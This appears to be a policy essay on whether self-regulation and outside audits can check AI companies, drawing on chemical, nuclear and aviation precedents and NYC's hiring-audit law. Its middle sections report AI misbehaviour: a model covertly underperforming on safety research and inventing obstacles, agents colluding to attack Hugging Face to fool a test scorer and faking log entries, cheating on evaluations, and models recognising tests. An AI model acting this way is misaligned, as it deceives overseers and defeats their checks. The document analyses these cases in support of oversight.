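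The industry's trade association launched a programme called Responsible Care in 1989. Every member had to adopt six codes containing more than 100 management practices, covering areas such as preventing pollution and preparing for emergencies. Each company set its own targets, judged its own progress and sent the association an annual report signed by its chief executive. No outsider checked the reports. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel members but had never expelled one for breaking the codes.

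King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the programme reduced pollution. They could do so because American factories must report their toxic emissions to the government whether or not they belong to a trade association. They studied 3,606 facilities from 1987 to 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, estimated the normal emissions for a facility of a given size and type, and compared each company's yearly progress with its rivals'.

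Members of Responsible Care improved no faster than non-members, and in the main analysis they improved more slowly. King and Lenox no longer found slower improvement when they compared companies only with their own earlier records, so they were cautious about saying the programme did harm. They also found that companies with high emissions for their size and sector were more likely to be members, much as untrustworthy websites were more likely to have TRUSTe's seal.

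King and Lenox suggest that membership may have acted as a smoke screen, because a company can enjoy the group's reputation without spending money on cleaner equipment if the public can't tell members apart. A more innocent explanation is that members may have reported their emissions more fully at the start, which would make them look dirtier than they were. Emissions also fell by nearly half across the whole industry, so members did get cleaner, but no faster than non-members.

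Later research is slightly more favourable. In *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013), Gamper-Rabindran and Finger estimated that membership raised toxic air pollution by about 16% compared with similar plants outside the programme. But in *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013), they found that membership made accidents less likely. This difference makes sense because an accident harms the plant's owner as well as its neighbours, while the neighbours bear most of the harm from routine emissions. We might expect AI companies, similarly, to be better at preventing failures that lose them customers than failures that mainly harm other people, such as applicants whom hiring software wrongly rejects.

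The association later tightened the programme. By 2002 it had replaced the codes with a new management system and added a compulsory security programme with third-party verification, according to an industry representative in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). It later also required outside certification of members' management systems. Because the association changed several things over a few years, a fall in pollution afterwards would not show what the outside certifiers contributed. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King writes that a federal government report credited his research with helping the programme achieve its promise. He thinks effective programmes need clear, impartial evaluation of members' compliance, as well as pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation.

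### The nuclear operators' body

Defenders of industry self-regulation usually cite the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). American nuclear operators founded it in 1979, months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. Its teams, which include experienced people from other operators' plants, visit every plant about every two years, inspect how staff run it and grade it.

Rees (1994) explained in *Hostages of Each Other* why operators tolerated this. Another serious accident anywhere in the country might have closed the whole industry, so each operator had a strong interest in how the others behaved. Chief executives learned one another's grades at an annual meeting, which embarrassed those with the lowest grades. A poor grade could also raise a plant's insurance premiums.

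The Nuclear Regulatory Commission backed this system with its power to close plants. King and Lenox note that INPO twice passed its assessment to the commission, which then made its own inspections and in one case ordered a shutdown. An operator that ignored INPO therefore risked losing its income.

It's hard to say how much safer INPO made the plants, because the government tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island and INPO keeps its plant reports confidential. Its visits did not prevent a near miss at Davis-Besse in Ohio, where workers discovered in 2002 that acid had eaten most of the way through the reactor's steel lid. But INPO seems to have been a much more serious check than Responsible Care was in its early years. It was also partly an outside check for each plant, which could not choose its inspectors or switch to more lenient ones.

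Frontier AI companies resemble nuclear operators in that there are few of them and a disaster at one would probably bring strict laws for all. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, observes that the whole industry often suffers when self-regulation fails, so each company is tempted to leave the effort to the others. Nuclear operators had less to gain by skimping on safety, because most were local electricity monopolies that did not compete for customers. AI companies compete fiercely, and a tester from a rival lab might learn valuable secrets. An AI version of INPO would probably need its own permanent staff, and it would also need a regulator with the power to stop a release.

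### Boeing's employees as the regulator's eyes

America's aviation regulator, the FAA, lets Boeing's employees do much of the certification of Boeing's aircraft. These employees are supposed to represent the FAA, but Boeing pays them. The FAA gets expertise that it would find hard to hire, from people who can see a design while it is still changing.

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after a flight-control system called MCAS repeatedly pushed their noses down. Years earlier, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator had taken more than ten seconds to respond when the system activated wrongly, and had judged the result catastrophic. The US House transportation committee reported in *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) that four Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about this test and did not tell the agency. In a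 2016 Boeing survey that the committee obtained, about four in ten respondents said they had perceived undue pressure.

The internal check found the danger in time to act on it, but the information went no further. Congress kept the delegation system, but a 2020 law gave the FAA a say in whom Boeing appoints and banned the company from interfering with those appointees. The internal teams that AI companies promised under the White House accord will have similar access and face similar pressure, but they will have no regulator like the FAA to report to.

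### How AI companies score on their promises

King and Lenox could measure chemical companies' emissions. No public register records comparable outcomes for AI companies, so researchers have mostly scored the companies' documents.

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. They rate written policies, so they can overstate or understate how well a company manages risk in practice.

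In 2023 the Biden administration obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined in 2024. The companies' promises included having outsiders attack their models to find weaknesses, protecting the models from theft and reporting on their safety. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored the companies on 30 yes-or-no questions based on these commitments. A company got a point for each action that its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed it had taken.

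The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights (the files that contain a trained model), where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

A zero can mean that a company broke its promise or that it published no evidence of keeping it. Most of the commitments did not require companies to publish anything, and companies have good reasons not to describe their security in detail. Some signatories barely develop models, and Apple had been a signatory for only about five months when the researchers stopped counting. Scores can also be too high, because they rely on what companies write about themselves. OpenAI's score of 83% means that it documented most of what it promised, which is encouraging but weaker evidence than an audit.

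The six highest scorers all belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Membership may encourage good behaviour, or the largest developers may publish more than the others. King and Lenox's result is a reason for caution, since chemical companies that joined their industry's programme also looked committed on paper.

Wang and colleagues attribute part of the uncertainty to the commitments' vague wording and to the fact that nobody was responsible for checking whether companies complied. They recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would show compliance, and suggest that companies could publish a report six months after signing. A buyer can ask a vendor for both in a contract.

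### What OpenAI caught in its own models

Companies sometimes find serious problems and act on them. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Reuters reported this in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), adding that, according to the Wall Street Journal, the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks.

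This is good evidence that an internal check can stop a launch. The company gave up a product it had presumably spent a lot of money on, though no law forced it to. OpenAI (2026) wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* that its stricter requirements are slowing its releases. Even so, it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, by November, so the decision seems to have delayed it by only weeks. Outsiders can't tell from this case what OpenAI would do if meeting its own standard meant falling a year behind its rivals.

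Two months later, OpenAI published a less flattering finding in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026), reporting that GPT-6 Astra did worse work on some safety research without saying so. Staff had seen the model abandon solutions that worked and invent obstacles. To test this, OpenAI gave it matched coding tasks, described either as safety research or as research to make models more capable. The model completed about 10% of the graded items when the tasks were described as safety research and about 16% when they were described as capability research. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap.

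OpenAI linked the drop to the model's ethical doubts. OpenAI thought an open refusal would arguably have been right for many of the tasks, such as teaching models to evade monitoring. It traced the growth of the gap to reinforcement learning, a training stage that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, but did not find the exact cause.

An outside assessor might well have missed this. OpenAI's staff noticed because they used the model for safety research, had versions from earlier points in training, and knew enough about the work to recognise an invented obstacle. A certifier who arrives for two weeks with a list of tests has none of these advantages, and by then the developer may have finished the training that caused the problem. A company that finds a fault early can retrain the model before any customer depends on it.

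But OpenAI's automated monitors mostly missed the behaviour, which should worry anyone who relies on them. Self-assessment also faces a new difficulty because AI companies increasingly use their own models to do research, including safety research. If a model quietly does poor work on safety tests for its successor, the company may get a falsely reassuring result that nobody at the company intended.

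We can't tell from either disclosure how many problems OpenAI finds, or how many of those it doesn't disclose. In Gujarat, researchers used back-checks to measure the rate of false passes. Nobody has an equivalent figure for AI companies' internal tests, and the rate could be high or low even if both disclosures are honest. Outsiders sometimes learn more when an incident forces closer scrutiny, as when METR investigated the attack by OpenAI's agents on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026.

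### Who can hold a company to its own rules

A company that writes its own rules can also loosen them. Google revised its framework shortly before a release that may have reached one of the old thresholds. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to publicly disclose any such adjustment and to keep its own safeguards at a more protective level. The clause is understandable, since a careful company that stops alone may not make the world much safer. But it also lets the least careful developer influence everyone's standards, which would be much harder if a law or a certifier's scheme set the limits.

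California's SB 53 is a partial remedy. It requires a large developer to follow the safety framework it publishes, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. That is little to a company that earns billions. The developer also still writes its own framework, so it can reduce its risk of a penalty by promising less. A regulator could address this by setting a minimum that every framework must contain.

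Employees are often the only people who know whether a company is following its rules, and in 2026 some of them left and said their companies were not doing enough. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026) reported that Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. It also reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, personally estimated the risk of extinction within a decade at more than 10% but judged current models to be low-risk. The two seem to disagree mainly about whether working at Anthropic is a good response to the danger.

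By early October David Robinson had also left OpenAI, calling its culture "broken". Robinson had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, which are much of the evidence available to outsiders. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when needed, according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026). OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra days earlier, which supports its claim about slowing down.

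Such statements are hard to weigh because people who resign in protest are not a random sample of staff, and a word like "broken" doesn't identify a skipped test or a hidden result. But those who stay usually have salaries and shares that depend on the company's success, so we can't infer much from their silence either. A regulator can learn more by asking a former employee which reports to request than by counting resignations. SB 53 protects some employees who report catastrophic risks, which may bring out specific facts sooner than a resignation would.

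On 8 October 2026, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. If many safety-minded staff follow this advice, the companies may find it harder to claim that they are being careful. They would also lose some of the people most likely to notice a model inventing obstacles, or to argue for shelving it.

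## Checking whether an outside assessor can see enough to judge

OpenAI's staff caught GPT-6 Astra quietly doing poor work because they used the model for their own research and could compare it with earlier versions. An outside assessor usually sees much less, so even one with no reason to lie may know less than the company does. A buyer should therefore find out what the assessor saw before relying on its opinion.

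The vendor claims that its CV-ranking software treats men and women alike and that engineers tested it for bias before release. An assessor needs different access to check each claim.

### What each kind of access can show

With black-box access, an assessor can only send a system inputs and study the outputs. To test software that scores CVs, it could submit thousands of pairs that differ only in the applicant's sex and compare the scores. The results would be good evidence of whether the software treats men and women alike, at least for the kinds of CV tested, but they would not show what the engineers did before release.

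Black-box tests are also better at finding faults than at ruling them out. If the software makes a serious error on one CV in 1,000, an assessor who tests 500 CVs has a 61% chance of seeing no such error, while one who tests 5,000 has less than a 1% chance. Brundage and colleagues point out that the worst behaviour found in an evaluation is only a lower limit on how badly a system can behave.

Gray-box access adds a partial view of how the system works. Many AI models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. If the ranking software did this, an assessor could look for cases where it treated a career break as a sign of low commitment. White-box access covers the whole model, including its weights and the values it computes for each input. A specialist might use these to check whether the software infers an applicant's sex from schools or hobbies. Researchers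 only partly understand what happens inside models, so even full access may not settle the question.

To find out whether engineers tested the software before release, the assessor needs records such as test results, logs and the minutes of the meeting that approved the launch. Brundage and colleagues call this outside-the-box access. Staff interviews also help, because engineers can describe what they did rather than what the policy required. For a frontier model, the assessor also needs a version without safeguards, to judge how much harm someone could do after bypassing them.

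The vendor's own testers can see all of this for software the vendor built. But many vendors build on a general-purpose model rented from another developer. These vendors can do little more than query the model, so their engineers see no more of it than an outsider would. The employer then depends on the model developer's assurance as well as the vendor's.

An assessor with good access can still look in the wrong place. Brundage and colleagues warn against "abstraction errors", in which an auditor correctly judges one part of a company and wrongly treats it as typical of the whole. A developer may run many versions of a model at once, and the public version may be the safest. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic disclosed the lapse in August 2026, and that the chats took place over eleven months. An assessor who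 tested only customer products would probably have missed this. The filters stayed off that long even though Anthropic's own staff had all the access they needed.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers of a frontier AI audit can tell how much the auditor checked.

| Level | What the auditor does | What the auditor takes on trust | What the auditor can detect | What the auditor can miss | Estimated cost |
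|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 (limited) | Queries one system for a few weeks; reads some internal documents and interviews key staff | Most of what the company states | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Abilities that take skill to bring out; gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2 (moderate) | Spends months with gray-box access, internal records and interviews across departments; repeats some of the company's tests | That the samples are typical and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | Negligence; cherry-picked test results; gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined | Problems outside the samples; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
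| AAL-3 (high) | Monitors the company for years, with full access to models, records and decisions | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Most concealment and corner-cutting; undisclosed major training runs | Extremely sophisticated deception; tampered hardware | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 (very high) | Verifies continuously with several teams, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Very little, such as the soundness of well-studied cryptography | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

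The authors admit that the cost estimates are very uncertain. In January 2026 they thought auditors could already work at AAL-1 and could reach AAL-2 by mid-year. They did not expect auditors to be able to reach AAL-3 or AAL-4 before 2027, even with heavy investment. They recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In some other industries, an AAL-1 engagement would not be thorough enough to count as an audit.

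For a buyer, the most important difference is between AAL-2 and AAL-3. At AAL-1 and AAL-2, an auditor may catch a careless company but probably not a dishonest one. An AAL-1 auditor of the breast implant maker PIP would have tested whatever gel PIP supplied. An AAL-2 auditor has to check that the model it tests is the one customers use, for example by comparing statistical patterns in the two models' outputs. This check might catch a crude substitution like PIP's.

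Even several million dollars a year is a small expense for a company that earns billions. But for a vendor with $3 million in annual profit, as in the earlier example, an AAL-1 audit would cost 10% to 20% of that profit. A bias test of one narrow product should cost less, since the estimates are for general-purpose systems, which can do harm in many more ways.

A company's own testers may have access close to AAL-3 without needing a contract. But they aren't independent, so outsiders must take their conclusions on trust.

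### What outsiders could see in early 2026

Very few assessors had anything like that access when Brundage and colleagues surveyed the field. Most could use frontier models only as ordinary customers do. Those with early access rarely got it more than a few weeks before launch, and some had only days to test. Developers hardly ever showed assessors training data, model internals or even basic documents about how they had trained the model.

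Some developers made the short testing periods worse by limiting how many queries an assessor could send. Others invalidated earlier results by updating the model halfway through an evaluation. Developers also often refused to promise not to train on the assessor's questions. A model trained on those questions may pass the next test just because they were in its training data.

Most contracts were confidential, and Google DeepMind often mentioned outside assessors without naming them, so readers could not ask the assessors what they had done. Probably only a few hundred people worked full-time on outside safety assessments of frontier AI. The UK's AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff, METR had 21 to 50, and Apollo Research, which specialises in tests for deception, had 15 to 20.

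Developers took part voluntarily and could refuse access next time, so an assessor that published an embarrassing finding risked losing access to future models. The honesty condition applies here too, except that the assessor stands to lose access rather than a fee. Those writers who work for evaluators have an interest in describing this problem, but they also know the contracts at first hand.

Companies' own testers face the same launch deadline as outside assessors, but they can start earlier, usually have far more computing power, and don't lose access to the model when they find something wrong.

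### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR has carried out several of the deepest publicly known outside assessments. It says it is funded by donations, though AI companies have given it access and free use of their models.

In October 2025, METR (2025) published a review that Anthropic had requested of its pilot report on "sabotage risk", the risk that a model's own harmful actions contribute to a catastrophe. Anthropic had concluded that this risk was very low but not negligible for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. It showed METR both the public draft and an unredacted one, so METR could judge whether the redactions were reasonable. Brundage and colleagues count this review among the first AAL-1 audits.

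METR (2026) reviewed the equivalent report on Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026, again with the unredacted text. It agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, though it thought several supporting claims needed more analysis. It also noted minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's alignment tests had missed. Some of METR's confidence came from evidence that anyone could see, since the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

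A later review was more critical. Anthropic had argued, mainly from a survey of 16 of its own staff, that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating scientific research. The survey asked whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) pointed out that the lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Someone who put the chance at 1% would therefore have given the same answer as someone who put it at 45%.

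Five of the 16 originally gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted those five to clarify their answers, then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. METR learned from its correspondence with Anthropic that one of the five had never directly answered the question, so the published statement was inaccurate. METR expected Anthropic to correct it. METR judged the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate, but still agreed that the risk was very low, mainly because of its own tests and the model's months in public use.

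METR found the survey's flaws from documents and correspondence, without needing to see inside the model. Anthropic's staff had the same documents and more, but published the statement without correcting it.

Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted sensitive parts, but did neither. It had allowed METR to say publicly that a review was under way, so outsiders would probably have noticed a veto. METR (2026) published both its original review and an updated one that accounted for Anthropic's expected corrections, so readers can see what the company changed after outside criticism.

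### Internal models at four companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a broader kind of assessment. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought, and told it how they used and monitored AI internally. METR assessed whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without any human's knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could start small ones but could not make them hard to shut down. An assessor could not have reached this conclusion by testing public products.

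The companies had no right to approve the public report, but each could redact its own confidential information. Until a company agreed to share any, it could also leave without anyone being told. METR admitted that it needs good relationships with the companies and that this affected its judgement about which redactions to resist. It left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, though a buyer choosing between them would have found these useful.

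METR's earlier work for OpenAI included recommendations, published in October 2025, on how the company had tested its gpt-oss model for dangerous abilities. In June 2026 METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, with access to its chain of thought and to a version without safeguards (METR, 2026). METR tried to estimate how long a software task, measured by the time a human would need, the model could complete half the time. The model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the answer. As a result, the estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success.

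METR did not consider either number a robust measurement. It still concluded, partly from other test scores that OpenAI had shared, that the model could not fully automate AI research. This judgement was reasonable, but it relied on OpenAI's own evidence where the outside test had failed.

METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish its article about the evaluation. METR understood that OpenAI would check only for confidential information, and reported that it changed no conclusions because of OpenAI's review. But OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore told readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

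### The investigation of OpenAI's agents

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI asked two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse what happened, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The investigators' report is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

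About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, so they could fool it. Some also experimented with faking entries in their own logs. The investigators found faked entries in about 7% of the transcripts, all small and easy to spot.

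The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and talked to nine of its researchers. They had planned to spend two days there reviewing about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. After they pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back twice and provided a much broader set, bringing the total to about 1,300 transcripts. This led them to revise their report substantially. An assessor who relies only on the first documents a company provides may be misled, even if the company is trying to help.

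Wijk and colleagues also checked whether important transcripts were missing. They picked 100 of the agents' messages at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. They concluded that their transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant messages. OpenAI had supplied both the messages and the transcripts, but a company would find it harder to doctor two sets of records so that they match than to doctor one. An assessor of hiring software could run a similar check by picking rejected applicants from an employer's files and looking for them in the vendor's logs.

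OpenAI decided which dates the investigation covered and agreed with the investigators on seven questions. The investigators did not examine whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked, whether its response was adequate, or how the agents had later broken into OpenAI's own systems. They could not query the main model involved. OpenAI said it had deactivated that model and that its own researchers couldn't use it either.

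The investigators also had too much text to read, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse most of it. Agents running on that model had taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues found that it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reviewing, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. OpenAI's employees would face the same problem with transcripts this long, although they would have more time to read them and a wider choice of models.

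METR took no payment for the investigation but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. The investigators could describe the general scope and terms of their work, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. They wrote that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where noted. They also changed some of the report's emphasis and tone after hearing from OpenAI, and kept in mind that companies might stop inviting outsiders if the experience was too unpleasant.

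Some commenters on the LessWrong forum's version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* were unimpressed. One argued that nobody should call the report independent when OpenAI could redact it and refuse access next time. Another thought it was much better than having only the company's account. The investigation is good evidence of what the agents did between 7 and 13 July, because the investigators read the agents' reasoning and tested the data for gaps. It provides almost no evidence on whether OpenAI had taken adequate precautions. Outsiders have to judge that from OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, which the investigators did not see before publication or verify.

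### Audits of whole systems

Few buyers of ordinary AI products will get anything as thorough as METR's work. In *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, Davis, Martin and Moon (2026) screened 4,259 documents and found 58 that audited, or proposed ways to audit, how the parts of an AI system work together and with their surroundings. They found large gaps between this work and traditional expectations of an audit, which in aerospace include an independent outside auditor and a recognised standard. Nearly two thirds of the 58 proposed a way to audit instead of applying an existing one.

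The review suggests that an assessor who has to judge a whole system will find few established methods for doing so. It doesn't show what share of commercial AI audits involve an outsider. Davis and colleagues searched in November 2024, before most of the engagements described above, and left out audits that examine only a model. Many commercial audits are also never published.

Suppose the ranking software passes a careful bias test, and an employer then connects it to a database that records part-time jobs as gaps in employment. The software may now mark down more women than men, although neither the software nor its certificate has changed. The vendor's engineers could miss this as easily as an outside assessor, because neither can see the employer's database. Somebody would have to test the software as the employer has set it up.

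### Certificates that go stale

An assessor tests a system at a particular time, and the vendor may change it the following week. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate finding can become misleading within days or weeks. The vendor can change the system without changing the model, by rewriting its standing instructions, loosening a filter or letting it use a new tool.

METR began reviewing Anthropic's survey on 6 March 2026 and published its review nine weeks later. The review covered Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models. By the time it was published, Anthropic had a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, which the review did not cover.

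A company's own assessments go out of date as fast as an outside assessor's. The Next Web reported that in August 2026 Anthropic gave itself a worse safety verdict than it had in February. But a company knows when it has changed a system and can repeat its tests the same day, while an outside assessor has to be told about the change or keep sending the system the same questions and watch for changes in its answers.

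Brundage and colleagues suggest that each certificate name the version and settings it covers, and lapse when either changes materially. They propose reviewing slow-moving matters such as company governance once or twice a year, examining releases and incidents as they happen, and monitoring a system's behaviour automatically and continuously. On this view, the yearly visit for an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is reasonable for management procedures but far too infrequent for a model that its developer updates every month.

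Nobody has yet agreed on how big a change must be to count as material. If every small update cancelled a certificate, vendors might delay useful repairs to avoid paying for another assessment. Until there is a rule, an employer can name the certified version in its contract and require the vendor to report changes to that version.

### Models that behave differently when tested

Some AI models can recognise a test and may behave better during it than in ordinary use. METR thought this might have weakened the results of Anthropic's alignment tests on Opus 4.6. It later saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about its test environment too. METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had caught that model misbehaving fairly openly. But it warned that a future model with a cleaner record might only have learned to hide its misbehaviour better.

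Running more tests does not solve this problem. An assessor who tries 5,000 CVs will almost certainly find an error that occurs once in 1,000, but only if the software treats those CVs like real ones. If the software runs on a model that can recognise tests, hundreds of CVs that differ only in the name might reveal that it is being tested. The assessor could instead mix a few invented applicants in with real ones, or study the software's past decisions. Studying past decisions requires records that the software cannot alter, and some of OpenAI's agents tried to alter their own records.

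The company's own testers have the same difficulty, since the tests that METR doubted were Anthropic's. But the company also has records of how its model behaves in real work, outside of tests. METR wrote that an ordinary pre-release evaluation cannot establish whether a model has learned to evade monitoring, because doing so requires deep access to the company's internal systems. An outsider with only a few weeks of queries before a launch therefore can't check for it.

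## New York City's required audits of hiring software

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required an independent audit before employers can use certain hiring software. According to *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024), it was the first law to set up outside audits of commercial AI systems. It can apply to CV-ranking software like that in the earlier examples.

### What the law requires

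An employer or employment agency may not use an "automated employment decision tool" in the city unless an auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. The employer must post a summary of the results on its website and tell applicants who live in the city that it uses such a tool. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

The audit compares how the tool treats applicants of different sexes, races and ethnicities, and combinations of these. It doesn't have to cover age, disability or pregnancy.

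New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* defines a bias audit as "an impartial evaluation by an independent auditor". The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) wrote and enforces the detailed rules, and its first draft left room for employers to audit themselves. In October 2022, a member of the public pointed out in comments on DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2022) that the auditor did not have to be a separate legal entity from the vendor or employer. The final version, in DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), excludes anyone who helped to develop, distribute or use the tool, works for the employer or vendor during the audit, or has a significant financial interest in either.

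Clients pay their auditors, so in practice the audit fee does not count as a disqualifying financial interest. The employer normally hires the auditor, but *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a guide to the law from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, confirms that a vendor may commission an audit of its own product. The employer remains responsible for making sure that an audit took place. The city does not approve auditors or keep a list of them. An auditor has the usual reasons to please a paying client, and the law does not provide for anyone to recheck the auditor's work.

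### Who decides whether the law applies

The law covers a tool only if it "substantially assists" or replaces human judgement. Under DCWP's rules, this means the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions.

Suppose one employer weights the software's score at 40%, and experience and a written test at 30% each. That employer needs an audit. A second employer uses the same software, which might be equally biased in both cases, but doesn't need an audit because it weights the score at 30% and the other two factors at 35% each.

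Each employer makes this judgement about itself, and applicants have no formal way to challenge it. Some of the people Groves and colleagues interviewed said that AI vendors and large employers had lobbied for a narrower definition. In the public comments on the rules, civil society groups often asked the city to drop the "substantially assist" test, while industry groups asked for it to stay.

### How the impact ratio works

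The auditor's main job is to calculate impact ratios. For a tool that picks applicants, the auditor divides the share of each group that advances by the highest share for any group. If 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance, the women's impact ratio is 40% divided by 50%, or 0.8.

American enforcement agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination. This "four-fifths rule" is a rule of thumb, so an employer with a lower ratio hasn't necessarily broken the law, and one with a higher ratio may still have done so.

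Local Law 144 doesn't use the four-fifths rule or any other pass mark. Under the law, an employer whose software advanced women at a third of the men's rate could publish that result and keep using the software. DCWP's sample audit includes a ratio of 0.33 for Asian women whom a hypothetical tool scored for "culture fit". DCWP reminds employers that other laws forbid discrimination, but those laws have their own enforcers.

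Missing information can greatly change a ratio. Suppose the employer in the example also had 20 applicants whose sex was not recorded and who did not advance. The auditor must report these applicants but leaves them out of the calculation.

| The 20 unrecorded applicants | Men who advance | Women who advance | Women's impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | 50 of 100 (50%) | 40 of 100 (40%) | 0.80 |
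| All women | 50 of 100 (50%) | 40 of 120 (33%) | 0.67 |
| All men | 50 of 120 (42%) | 40 of 100 (40%) | 0.96 |

The actual disparity behind the published 0.8 could therefore be serious or almost nonexistent. DCWP forbids inferred data, so auditors cannot fill in missing details by guessing applicants' sex or race from their names.

### What 116 audits contained

For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours looking for every audit published under the law up to early November 2024. They found 44 reports, which covered 116 audits by 11 auditors. Two of the six researchers worked for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a campaign group.

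Only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies had a published audit, although an industry report found that more than 98% of them use software to manage applications. Many of the others may not have been breaking the law, either because their software doesn't rank or select anyone or because they give its output too little weight for the law to apply.

Of the 116 audits, 53% included at least one impact ratio below 0.8. All of these low ratios concerned race or combinations of race and sex. An audit can contain a dozen or more ratios, some for very small groups, so one low ratio may be due to chance. But auditors did report some results their clients would have disliked.

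The researchers found larger problems in the data behind the ratios. In 83% of audits, some applicants' race or sex was missing, and in several, these applicants far outnumbered the rest. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how low each ratio could fall, much as in the table above. If all the applicants with missing data belonged to the group in question, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. They acknowledge that this assumption is extreme. When they assumed instead that these applicants had the same mix of races and sexes as the others, the figure was 28%. Neither number measures how many tools were biased, but a reader of these audits often can't rule bias out.

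The law also lets auditors pool data from several employers. Suppose ten employers each have 100 male and 100 female applicants. At nine of them, 50 men and 50 women advance, but at the tenth, 50 men and only 25 women do. The ratio of women's to men's selection rates is 0.5 at the tenth employer and 0.95 in the pooled data, and that employer may publish the pooled ratio if it contributed its data. Gerchick and colleagues often could not tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the audit. They also found identical results in reports from different employers, possibly because of pooling.

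Auditors may use test data when there is too little real data, and the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection sets no standard for the test data's quality. About 16% of the reports used test data. Some auditors made up applicants and scored them with a random number generator. Random scores tend to make every group look about equal, however biased the real software is.

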